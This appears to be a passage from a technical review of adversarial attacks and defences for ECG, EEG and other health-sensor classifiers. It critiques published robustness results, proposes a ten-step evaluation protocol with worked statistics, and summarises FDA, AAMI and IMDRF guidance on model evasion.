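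Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that the physics of radio provides a natural defence, but the results could also mean that their constrained attack did a poor job of finding perturbations that fool the network. As they describe it, the attack smooths the entire perturbation again after each of its 100 steps and scales it back to full size. The repeated smoothing can erase the progress of earlier steps. The constrained version of PGD also had to balance fooling the network against keeping the altered data statistically similar to the original.

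Han and colleagues' smooth ECG attack accounted for the smoothing at every step and still succeeded 74% of the time. A similar test on Wi-Fi signals would help show whether a network is robust or the attack on it is weak. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also cite earlier work in which attackers used radio transmitters to imitate gestures, so physical limits don't rule out every attack.

They simulated the constraints at the network's input and sent nothing over the air. Their results don't establish whether a transmitter could send the perturbations that met the constraints, or whether it could send others that the constraints exclude.

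### Changing the order instead of the signal

All of these attacks change the signal, so a tester can measure the difference between the original and altered versions. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the order in which a monitoring system receives heartbeats, not the heartbeats themselves.

The system backs up its classifier with conformal prediction, which returns a set of all plausible labels instead of a single label. If the classifier mistakes a dangerous ventricular beat for a normal one, the set may still include "ventricular" and alert a doctor. In tests on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia dataset with no attack, conformal prediction recovered 70% of the ventricular beats that one classifier missed and 73% of those that another missed.

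A label stays in the set if

1 − p ≤ q

where p is the probability that the classifier gives the label and q is a threshold for that label. The threshold changes as doctors confirm earlier diagnoses. With the settings in the study, each confirmed ventricular beat that the set had missed raises the ventricular threshold by 0.072, and each one that it had included lowers it by 0.008. The threshold also drifts slowly back towards its starting value. The order of the confirmations therefore affects which labels the system considers plausible for the next heartbeat.

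In one successful attack, 1 − p for the target beat was 0.906. In the original order, the threshold was 0.959 when the beat arrived, so "ventricular" stayed in the set. After the attack reordered earlier beats, the threshold was 0.880 and the label dropped out. The target beat, its classifier scores and the content of the earlier beats were the same in both cases. The threshold fell by 0.079, about as much as it would if one missed beat were delayed past the target and one included beat were moved ahead of it.

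Vashagh and Vashagh attacked only ventricular beats that the classifier had missed and the second layer had recovered. The attack suppressed 4 of 6 beats for one classifier and 6 of 10 for the other in MIT-BIH recordings that hadn't been used to choose its settings. The samples are so small that the 95% confidence intervals run from 30% to 90% and from 31% to 83%. With the same settings, the attack suppressed 5 of 15 beats for each classifier on a second dataset, INCART.

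Random reordering within the same limits succeeded only 4.4% and 12.0% of the time on MIT-BIH, so accidental delays would seldom have the same effect. These rates are a weak baseline for the search method because they average over 128 random orders for each beat, while the attack keeps the best order it finds. A fairer baseline would be the share of beats for which at least one of the 128 random orders worked.

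The feedback in the experiment was also unusually fast. A confirmed diagnosis arrived after two or four further heartbeats, depending on the classifier. If the system processes every beat, four beats take about three seconds at a normal heart rate, which is too short for a doctor to check anything. The attack could reorder 16 or 24 beats. If the delay were longer than that, no confirmed diagnosis for those beats would arrive before the target, and the attacker would have to reorder older beats.

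The attack moves heartbeats within the sequence without altering them, so L2, DTW and every other distance in this comparison are zero between each beat and its original, whether or not the attack succeeds. The classifier's outputs don't change either, so its robust accuracy stays the same. The relevant budget is the maximum number of places a beat can move. When Vashagh and Vashagh reduced it from eight to four, the number of successes on the same six MIT-BIH beats fell from four to one.

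## Tests of defences under different attacks and distances

A defence changes how a classifier is trained or how it processes a signal, so that small perturbations no longer change its prediction. Researchers usually test a defence with the same distance metric they used to build it. An attacker can choose a different metric, so it matters whether a classifier defended under one metric is also robust under another.

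### Adversarial training

The most common defence, adversarial training, exposes the network to attacks while it learns:

1. Take a batch of training recordings.
2. Attack the current network on each recording, usually with PGD, within a chosen distance and budget.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered recordings, keeping the original labels.
4. Move to the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed.

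Step 2 slows training because a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every batch. It also determines which perturbations the network learns to resist.

Complete robustness under one distance can imply robustness under another if the first allows every perturbation that the second allows. Han and colleagues' smooth ECG attack keeps every sample within the L-infinity budget ε, so a network that resisted every perturbation available to PGD with that budget would also resist the smooth ones. The reverse isn't true, because training on smooth perturbations may not include any jagged ones. Similarly, if DTW sums squared differences, complete robustness within a DTW budget implies robustness within the same budget on squared L2 distance, but not the reverse. Real networks resist only some perturbations, so this reasoning doesn't replace testing.

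### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's answer on a particular recording. A common method, randomised smoothing, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the recording and add random noise to each.
2. Classify the copies and return the most common label.
3. Use the size of the majority to calculate how far the recording could move before another label might win. This distance is the certified radius.

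The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original network. It holds only for L2 distance with Gaussian noise and L1 distance with Laplace noise. Beyond the guaranteed radius, the classifier may or may not fail.

Some certificates carry over to another distance, but with a smaller radius. If all 9,000 samples of a recording move by 0.01, the L2 distance is 0.95, so an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.01. The L2 certificate guarantees no DTW radius, because moving a spike by one sample can change the recording by more than the L2 radius while leaving the DTW distance at 0.

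### ECG ensembles under PGD and smooth attacks

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tested ensembles of three networks that average their predictions. They tried to make the networks rely on different features, so that a single perturbation would be less likely to fool all three. Decorrelation penalises a network if a linear formula can predict its internal features from another network's. Fourier partitioning gives one network the whole recording and the other two different frequency bands.

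For comparison, they trained ensembles on PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 10. The table shows accuracy on the PhysioNet 2017 data. All attacks used 20 steps.

| Ensemble | No attack | PGD, ε = 10 | Smooth, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 50 | Smooth, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 68.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 15.1% | 12.1% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
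| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 58.6% | 62.4% |

Training on PGD examples also protected the ensembles against smooth attacks, as expected from the overlap between the two sets of perturbations. Without adversarial training, the decorrelated ensemble was less accurate under the smooth attack than under PGD at ε = 50. PGD must therefore have missed some successful perturbations, and the ensemble's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 12.1%.

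The same thing happened to the ordinary ensemble on CPSC2018, which has twelve leads and nine labels. At a budget of 0.05, its accuracy was 13.5% under PGD and 7.5% under the smooth attack. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy without an attack much more on this dataset, from 80.3% to 58.4%. For the ensemble with adversarial training alone, the paper reports identical results for PGD and the smooth attack on every measure at all four budgets. One set is probably a copying error, so these results can't establish whether the protection carried over from one attack to the other. The version that also used decorrelation had an accuracy of 34.0% under PGD and 33.2% under the smooth attack at a budget of 0.05.

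Wiedeman and Wang contrast the 74% success rate in Han's study with a 33.18% error rate for their ordinary ensemble at the same budget. That error rate comes from PGD, not the smooth attack, and includes recordings the ensemble misclassified before any attack. Han and colleagues also used 60 steps against one network, while the PGD attack divided 20 steps among three. The difference therefore overstates the benefit of an ensemble.

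The partitioned ensembles were meant more to signal uncertainty when wrong than to avoid errors. Wiedeman and Wang measured the share of recordings on which an ensemble was either right and confident or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Under PGD at ε = 50, this share was 67.7% for the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble and 17.5% for the ordinary one. The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble was right on only 5.6% of recordings, but a clinic could have used its uncertainty to refer many of the errors to a doctor.

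### Lipschitz constraints with channel suppression

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training with two changes to the network. The system, CASLCNet, learns how much each internal channel contributes to each diagnosis and weakens the channels that contribute little to the predicted one. Its final layers measure L-infinity distances between their inputs and stored weights. If no input to these layers changes by more than t, no output does either, which is a Lipschitz constraint with a constant of 1.

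The constraint covers only the final layers. Earlier layers can still turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in its features, so the design doesn't certify the whole network.

For single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH dataset, they trained with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.1 and tested with 100 steps:

| Attack | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
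| PGD | 92.4% | 90.4% | 85.3% | 53.3% | 23.2% |
| Smooth | 92.4% | 91.7% | 89.6% | 83.6% | 78.2% |

When perturbations exceeded the training budget, accuracy collapsed under PGD but fell slowly under the smooth attack. The smooth attack was also more restricted than in Han's study. Both used windows of up to 19 samples, but at 125 samples a second the longest window covers 152 milliseconds, compared with 63 in Han's study.

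The main result for PGD is a robust accuracy score of 91.03%, which summarises accuracy over a range of budgets. It matches the geometric mean of accuracy without an attack and average accuracy over budgets up to 0.1. In the paper, the stated range extends to 0.3, which would lower the score to about 78%.

The CPSC2018 results are less reliable. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as without an attack. MI-FGSM, a similar attack that adds momentum to its steps, reduced it to 61.3% with the same budget and number of steps. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.3% at this and every larger budget, although the paper reports 82.0% under PGD at 0.05 and 74.7% at 0.1. The smooth attack raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.4% at a budget of 0.1.

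The final layers may explain why PGD did so badly. An L-infinity distance depends only on the largest difference, so its gradient reflects only one feature at a time. Replacing the standard final layer with these layers raised the robust accuracy score on CPSC2018 from 31.85% to 50.28%, and adding channel suppression raised it to 83.01%. Some of this improvement could come from gradients being less useful to the attack rather than from there being fewer adversarial examples.

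### Causal physiological representation learning

In their December 2025 *CPR* study, Jia and Liao tested only smooth attacks. Their method, causal physiological representation learning (CPR), uses a mask that marks the heart's waves to split an ECG into two codes, one for the waves and one for the background. During training, it penalises differences between a recording's wave code and that of a one-step adversarial version.

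They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and balance missed diagnoses against false alarms. These are the results on the PTB-XL dataset:

| Defence | No attack | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense (noise removal) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

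CPR and randomised smoothing have equal F1 scores under this attack. Jia and Liao conclude that CPR matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, but they report no certified radius for either. CPR's practical advantage is speed, since it classifies each recording once instead of many times.

Adversarial training did clearly better than CPR under attack and equally well without one. Jia and Liao's objection to it is the amount of computation it needs. They did not test either defence against PGD, so it is unknown whether training on smooth attacks also protects against jagged ones.

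A simpler version that only separates the two codes scored 0.608 under attack, against 0.613 for full CPR in the same comparison, so the rest of the design may add little. Jia and Liao also offer a proof that changes outside the mask do not affect the ideal encoder's output. The proof relies on the training loss excluding reconstruction errors outside the mask, but the encoder can still use samples outside the mask to reconstruct those inside it.

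### Training on statistical features and DTW

In 2022, Belkhouja and Doppa trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, then tested them with an attack that uses a different distance, limiting changes in statistical features. They made the test examples on a separate, ordinary network. On two movement datasets, WISDM and HAPT, these examples produced the chosen wrong label at least 70% of the time in most settings. Success rates were lower on two other datasets.

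Training with standard attacks therefore didn't reliably protect these networks against the feature-based attack. As with the DTW-based attack, larger changes to the input could also explain this, because training with the fast gradient sign method and PGD used budgets below 0.4, while the feature-based attack has no Lp limit.

Training on feature-based examples improved accuracy on unaltered recordings for some networks, from 90% to 97% in one case and from 83% to 96% in another. Training on the standard attacks tended to lower accuracy. Belkhouja and Doppa attribute the drop to perturbations that changed the true label, but they did not check the labels directly.

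They also offer a certificate for changes in a signal's mean. They compute it by comparing the network's outputs under two kinds of random noise, one centred on zero and one with an offset in each channel. On WISDM, about 28% of recordings had a certified radius of at least 1.

The theorem covers only a constant offset combined with random noise, but Belkhouja and Doppa interpret the radius as covering any signal whose mean is close enough to the original's. That interpretation can't be correct, because every recording in a z-normalised dataset has a mean of zero, so a certificate of any radius would require the classifier to give every recording the same label.

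Belkhouja and colleagues train under DTW with the varied examples from their random-pairing attack and report that this improves robustness. Because that attack pushes its examples away from the original signal, a network could learn to resist them and still fail on signals closer to the original.

### Wasserstein smoothing

In 2023, Wang and colleagues adapted a certified defence for images, Wasserstein smoothing, to heart signals. It adds Laplace noise to the amounts that the transport plan moves between time steps, instead of adding noise directly to the samples. Their condition for a certificate can be rearranged to give the radius:

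ζ = σ / (2√2) · ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the average score of the correct class over the noisy copies, and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.016. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but usually lowers p.

With σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy of up to 100% for radii below 0.01. None of their networks was that accurate on ordinary recordings, so they may have left out recordings the networks already misclassified. They also found that certified accuracy stopped falling once the radius passed 0.1. A radius of 0.1 would require p to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1, which 100 copies can't establish. Even if every copy scored 1, the 95% confidence bound on p would be 0.97, enough for a radius of only 0.012.

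A separate test used ten times as much noise, σ = 0.1, on examples that had already fooled the original network. Smoothing restored some correct answers when the Wasserstein distance was small. Above a distance of about 0.06, the gain was limited and no longer depended on it. With an L-infinity bound of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gain was very small at every Wasserstein distance.

The theorem also requires the original and altered signals to have the same total. The attack doesn't enforce this, so the certificate may not apply to the test examples.

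### Two EEG defences

*Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (Chen, Wang and Wu, 2024) combines adversarial training with a step that makes recording sessions more alike. This step rescales and mixes each session's EEG channels so that on average they are uncorrelated and equally strong. The table shows balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) for EEGNet, a small network used here to recognise four imagined movements. The attack budgets are fractions of the signal's standard deviation.

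| Training | Aligned | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.05 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 60.78% | 1.05% | 0.94% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | no | 55.99% | 21.37% | 20.95% |
| Ordinary | yes | 69.79% | 19.01% | 18.45% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | yes | 73.28% | 36.70% | 36.34% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | yes | 67.48% | 53.15% | 53.00% |

With alignment, training at ε = 0.01 improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Training at 0.05 gave more protection but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered signals. AutoAttack, which includes a method that doesn't use gradients, was barely more effective than PGD, so hidden gradients are less likely to explain the robustness. However, all the attacks used L-infinity distance and budgets of at most 0.05.

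Chen, Wang and Wu computed the perturbations after alignment, so a budget of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a change of 0.05 at the electrodes. Suppose two channels each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.96. If one rises by 0.05 and the other falls by 0.05, alignment multiplies both changes by five, to 0.25. Comparisons between aligned networks are fair, but when an aligned network is compared with an unaligned one, the same budget permits different changes at the electrodes.

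In June 2026, Chowdhury and Hossain reported in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* that a lightweight network averaged 99.97% accuracy under attack. They converted EEG signals into spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They describe projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, but report results only for the one-step fast gradient sign method.

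The reported accuracy can't be a measure of robustness, because it is higher with an attack than without one. The network scored 88.21% without an attack and between 99.94% and 100% with one, although another column of the same table gives 73.02% after an attack. A larger comparison network, DeepConvNet, went from 47.66% without an attack to 99.44% at a budget of 0.1. The higher scores may come from versions trained on one-step examples. The attack computes its perturbation from the true label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

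The reported accuracy of 99.94% at the largest budget, 0.5, would also be impossible under a strong attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget could turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network would then give every image the same label, and with four equally common classes it would be right 25% of the time.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester redesigns for the defence under test. The tester works out why standard attacks might fail, changes the attack to overcome the problem, and makes sure it targets every part of the system it has to fool. For example, if a defence adds random noise, the attack can average its gradients over many noisy copies.

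Wiedeman and Wang adapted PGD and the smooth attack to the three-network ensemble by switching to a different network at each step, although some passages in their paper describe an attack on only one network. They didn't adapt either attack to the uncertainty score, which measures disagreement among the networks. An attack that pushed all three towards the same wrong label could fool the ensemble while keeping that score low.

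Chen, Wang and Wu attacked the adversarially trained networks with full knowledge of their weights, so the attacks took the training into account. They didn't attack the raw EEG through the alignment step.

None of the other studies describes an attack adapted to its defence. For CASLCNet, a tester could replace the maximum in the final layers with a smooth approximation and target the part that weights the channels. An attack on CPR could concentrate on the waves inside the mask. Wang and colleagues tested Wasserstein smoothing with examples made for the unprotected network, so their accuracy gains may overstate the protection it gives.

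### Which results can be compared

| Defence | Training distance | Test distance | Attack steps | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASLCNet | L-infinity | L-infinity, including smooth | 100 for PGD and smooth | none described |
| Decorrelated and partitioned ensemble | none | L-infinity, including smooth | 20, shared by three networks | for the label, not the uncertainty score |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | L-infinity | L-infinity, including smooth | 20, shared by three networks | for the label, not the uncertainty score |
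| CPR | one-step attack, distance not stated | smooth | not reported | none described |
| Belkhouja and Doppa's networks trained on standard attacks | Lp distances | statistical features | up to 5,000, on another network | no |
| Wasserstein smoothing | none | Wasserstein with an L-infinity bound | reused finished examples | no |
| Alignment-based adversarial training | L-infinity | L-infinity | 1, or 20 for PGD and AutoAttack | for the network, not the alignment |
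| Lightweight EEG network | not stated | L-infinity on spectrograms | 1 | none described |

The safest comparisons are between defences tested against the same attack on the same data in a single study. These include Wiedeman and Wang's ensembles, the defences in the CPR study, and Chen, Wang and Wu's aligned networks. Results from PGD and smooth attacks are also comparable when the network and budget are the same. The lower of the two accuracies is then an upper limit on robust accuracy within the L-infinity budget.

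Results from different studies can't be ranked even when they report the same dataset, attack and budget. On CPSC2018 at a budget of 0.05, accuracy under PGD was 82.0% for CASLCNet and 34.0% for the decorrelated, adversarially trained ensemble. The CASLCNet study used eight leads and 50 test recordings per class, while the ensemble study used all twelve leads and a tenth of the dataset. The studies also used different numbers of attack steps, and results under MI-FGSM had already shown that CASLCNet's figure was too high.

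CPR's F1 score of 0.632 isn't comparable with either accuracy, because the measure and dataset differ and the main results omit the budget. A budget of 0.05 is 5% of a standard deviation in the alignment study but an absolute change of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in the CPSC2018 tests.

A certified radius gives a lower limit on robustness and a successful attack gives an upper limit. The two can bracket the true value only if they concern the same classifier and distance. Wang and colleagues calculated the certificates with σ = 0.01 but ran the accuracy test with σ = 0.1, so their results can't be combined to bracket the true value.

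## What a fair evaluation should include

Studies of health-sensor classifiers differ so much in their data, distance metrics, attack settings and ways of counting that readers can compare few of their results. A tester can avoid most of this problem by settling those choices before running any attacks. Each of the following ten steps guards against a fault found in published studies.

### The protocol

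1. Name the harm and the attacker. Someone who wants a heart monitor to miss an arrhythmia needs the label "normal", while someone billing for needless treatment needs the opposite error, so the harm determines which errors count. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. They warn that a claim of robustness with no stated attacker is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

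2. Split the data by patient. ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a network may do unusually well on new recordings from people it saw in training. No patient should appear in both the training and the test data. A third group of patients is useful for choosing between defences. If the attack uses one perturbation for everyone, the tester must compute it on patients outside the test set.

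3. Measure every perturbation with several distances, including at least one that no attack minimised. An attack tends to look best on its own distance. L-infinity, L2, the smoothness metric and DTW make a reasonable set because they respond to different things: the largest change, the total change, roughness, and what remains after realignment.

4. Set the budgets in physical units and compare them with the sensor's noise. For an ECG, the tester can estimate the noise from the flat stretches between heartbeats. With noise of 0.01 millivolts, budgets of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 millivolts range from one to twenty times the noise. A change of 0.1 millivolts is already the usual threshold for a raised ST segment, so at the two largest budgets an unchanged diagnosis is doubtful.

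5. Give every attack the same tuning effort and the same query limit, as AttackBench does for queries. A limit makes attacks comparable, but it can make a classifier look too robust. To measure the classifier, the tester should raise the limit until the results stop changing. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and trying at least ten random starting points.

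6. Plot accuracy against the budget, from zero up to the point where the attack succeeds on every recording. A single budget can reverse a ranking, and a curve that never reaches zero accuracy reveals a failing attack.

7. Run several different attacks and keep the worst result for each recording. The basic iterative method and PGD are so similar that using both adds little. A more varied set would include PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, an attack that sees only the final label, and examples transferred from a similar network. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred inputs. If these succeed where the other attacks failed, the other attacks need work.

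8. If the classifier has a defence, adapt the attack to it. The attacker should know how the defence works, though not random numbers that it draws afresh for each recording. It also helps to attack the same network with the defence removed, because an attack that fails there too is probably broken.

9. Apply the limits of the signal chain, which is everything between the electrode and the network. Filters remove some frequencies, and a converter that records in steps of 5 microvolts erases any change of less than 2.5 microvolts to a stored sample. In a standard twelve-lead ECG, lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, so an attack that changes each lead separately can create a recording that no set of electrodes could produce. These limits matter less if the attacker can alter the network's input directly.

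10. Check that the original diagnosis still holds. If it doesn't, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

The ninth step has a parallel in tabular patient data. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, point out that body mass index depends on height and weight, so an attack that changes one of these must also change the index. Success rates and Lp distances don't measure whether it does.

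### Counting the results for 1,000 recordings

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test recordings right. At the same budget, attack A flips 500 of those 900 and attack B flips 450. Both attacks flip some of the same recordings, so together they flip 700.

| | Recordings flipped | Still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| Attack A | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| Attack B | 450 | 450 | 45% |
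| Worst case per recording | 700 | 200 | 20% |

Both attacks succeed on 250 recordings, only A succeeds on another 250, and only B succeeds on 200. An attacker who knows the model can try both attacks on each recording and keep whichever works, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%. It could be lower, because a third attack might flip some of the remaining 200. Reporting only the stronger attack would overstate robust accuracy at 40%, and averaging the two would overstate it at 42.5%.

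The success rate for the same test depends on which errors and recordings are counted. The attacks caused errors on 700 of the 900 recordings that the classifier had labeled correctly, a rate of 77.8%. Counting every error after the attack gives 800 out of 1,000 recordings, or 80%, but 100 of those errors predate the attack. Dividing the 700 new errors by all 1,000 recordings gives 70%. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that papers differ on whether the classifier must get the original input right. If testers publish all the counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

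None of these figures separates missed arrhythmias from false alarms. Suppose 800 of the recordings are normal and 200 show an arrhythmia, and the classifier gets 740 and 160 of them right. Here are two of the ways in which attacks could flip 700 recordings:

| | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed arrhythmias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 60 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| Attacks flip 690 normal, 10 arrhythmia | 20% | 750 of 800 | 50 of 200 |
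| Attacks flip 540 normal, 160 arrhythmia | 20% | 600 of 800 | 200 of 200 |

In the first case, doctors would get many false alarms but would still see three quarters of the arrhythmias, while in the second the monitor would miss all of them.

When a classifier has more than two labels, an untargeted attack can understate the danger. It may stop once it has changed atrial fibrillation to "other rhythm", a label that still sends the trace to a doctor. To count missed arrhythmias, the tester should use a targeted attack that tries to get each abnormal recording classified as "normal". Carlini and colleagues give a similar example from software security, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

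### Checking the diagnosis

Cardiologists can't read every altered recording, but they can read a random sample. In the example, three cardiologists might label 100 of the 700 flipped recordings, shuffled with 100 unaltered ones, without seeing the originals of the flipped recordings. Their labels for the unaltered recordings show how often they disagree with the reference label even when nothing has been changed.

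Suppose the alteration changed the diagnosis in six of the 100. At that rate, about 42 of the 700 would be invalid, leaving about 658 valid adversarial examples and raising the upper limit on robust accuracy from 20% to about 24%. Because a sample of 100 is small, the true share of changed diagnoses could be from about 2% to 13%, even if every trace came from a different patient.

Software can help screen for implausible recordings. Itzhakev and colleagues compare each altered record with real records from the class that the model now predicts. An altered ECG that the network now classifies as "normal" would be compared with real normal ECGs. This test can find recordings that look out of place, but it can't replace a diagnosis.

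### Many recordings from few patients

An attack that works on one of a patient's recordings will often work on the others, because they come from the same heart and electrode positions. Twenty recordings from one person therefore contain less information than one recording from each of twenty people.

Suppose the 1,000 recordings come from 50 patients, with 20 recordings each. If all were independent, the 95% interval for a robust accuracy of 20% would run from 17.5% to 22.5%. The usual correction for grouped data gives an effective number of recordings:

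effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the number of recordings, m is the number per patient, and r is the correlation between the results for two recordings from the same patient. With r = 0.5, the 1,000 recordings give as much information as about 95 independent ones, and the interval widens to 12–28%.

In practice nobody knows r in advance, and patients contribute different numbers of recordings. Resampling by patient deals with both problems:

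1. Draw 50 patients at random from the 50, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the recordings of each patient drawn, and include them twice if the patient comes up twice.
3. Calculate robust accuracy, missed arrhythmias and false alarms.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

To compare two classifiers, the tester should use the same patients for both in each draw and calculate the difference between their results. Some patients are hard for any classifier, and this pairing removes much of the variation they cause.

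Resampling can't make up for having too few people. The test of attacks on single sensors used recordings from only two people, so resampling by person could give only three different samples: the first person twice, the second twice, or one of each. All the heartbeats in ECGFiveDays come from one man, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much robustness varies between patients.

The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of patients. It doesn't account for a weak attack, which would make every resampled result too high. For attacks with random starts, the tester should separately repeat the whole attack several times and report how much the result changes.

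### Ordinary noise as a baseline

Electrodes slip and patients move, so a classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. A tester needs to count these mistakes to judge how many more an attack causes.

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (Venton, Harris and colleagues, 2021) measured this robustness using one recording from each of 2,678 people, of whom 976 had atrial fibrillation, 918 were healthy and 784 had a lowered ST segment. Venton and colleagues filtered the recordings and then added real noise from slow baseline drift, electrode movement and body movement, separately and together.

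They converted one lead of each ECG into a scalogram, which resembles a spectrogram, and an attractor, which plots the signal against delayed copies of itself and captures the shape of the heartbeat. A network pretrained on everyday photographs then classified these images. The table shows its F1 scores, where "noisy" means all three kinds of noise combined.

| Training and test data | Attractor | Scalogram |
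|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Noisy, noisy | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A robustness study should report how noisy its training recordings were, because the baseline depends on the training data. The network trained on clean recordings had its score drop by up to 0.18 when it classified noisy ones, while a network trained on noisy recordings lost less than 0.05 on clean ones.

Venton and colleagues set the combined noise between 5 and 10 decibels below the signal, which makes its typical size 32% to 56% of the signal's. In an ECG with a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, that is about 0.06 to 0.11 millivolts. The common attack budget of 0.1 on z-normalised data allows only 0.02 millivolts in the same ECG, so ordinary noise can be several times larger than a perturbation that researchers call adversarial.

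These F1 scores can't serve as the baseline for another network, particularly one that reads the raw signal. Venton and colleagues suggest that converting an ECG to a picture might weaken very small attacks, but they didn't test this. A tester should instead add noise to the recordings under attack and classify them with the same network. Recorded noise at its natural strength shows how well the device would work in daily use. The same noise, scaled to the L2 distance of each adversarial perturbation, shows how much of the damage only an attacker could cause. If the scaled noise flipped 30 of the 900 correct recordings in the example, nearly all of the 700 flips caused by the attacks would be due to their design. If it flipped 500, the classifier would be vulnerable to noise in general.

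### How the protocol compares with earlier advice

Much of the protocol comes from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote it because other researchers were quickly breaking most published defences. The guide covers the stated attacker, the curves, the worst case per input and the adaptive attack. It also asks researchers to release their code and trained models. In one earlier review, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them.

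Carlini and colleagues warned against following their own checklist blindly. They wrote that a useless defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences of the time didn't meet them all. A tester could likewise follow all ten steps here and still miss an attack that breaks the defence, because no list can specify in advance how to break a new one.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues was meant mainly for image classifiers. It omits most of what health sensors add, including patients who contribute many recordings, perturbation budgets in millivolts, filters and linked leads, and diagnoses that only an expert can confirm. Carlini and colleagues planned to update the guide as common mistakes changed. Other researchers have since extended parts of it, with Pintor and colleagues' indicators of attack failure in 2022 and AttackBench in 2024.

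### What medical-device regulators ask

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that lists "model evasion" among the cybersecurity risks and describes it as crafting or modifying inputs so that a model misclassifies them.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how their security tests address the model's risks. The tests should include at least fuzz testing, which feeds a device malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither necessarily includes a gradient attack. A device could handle every malformed file correctly and still misread an adversarial ECG, which is a well-formed recording with plausible voltages. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks to counter evasion, and it wants manufacturers to explain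 how they manage any loss of accuracy.

The draft isn't binding and hadn't been finalized as of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the coming twelve months.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final but nonbinding guidance for medical devices in general. It recommends tests of misuse, unexpected inputs and robustness, and reports that describe how independent the testers were from the developers. It also recommends that manufacturers consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. For a classifier, a universal perturbation is an obvious example, because the same pattern might work on every device that runs the same network.

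The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) is more specific about machine learning in its technical report *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), which covers threats from data collection through to maintenance. The report lists 15 types of threat, including inputs crafted to cause misclassification, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The FDA added the report to its list of recognised standards with effect from 19 February 2026 (Arnett; AAMI, 2026). Hogan Lovells also describes a sharp rise in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, even those whose only connection is a USB port.

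Other regulators are taking a similar approach. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, which lists evasion as a threat and mentions threat modelling as part of secure design. The IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance. ISO, the international standards body, has a guide to applying medical-device risk management to machine learning, whose topics include information security and model testing.

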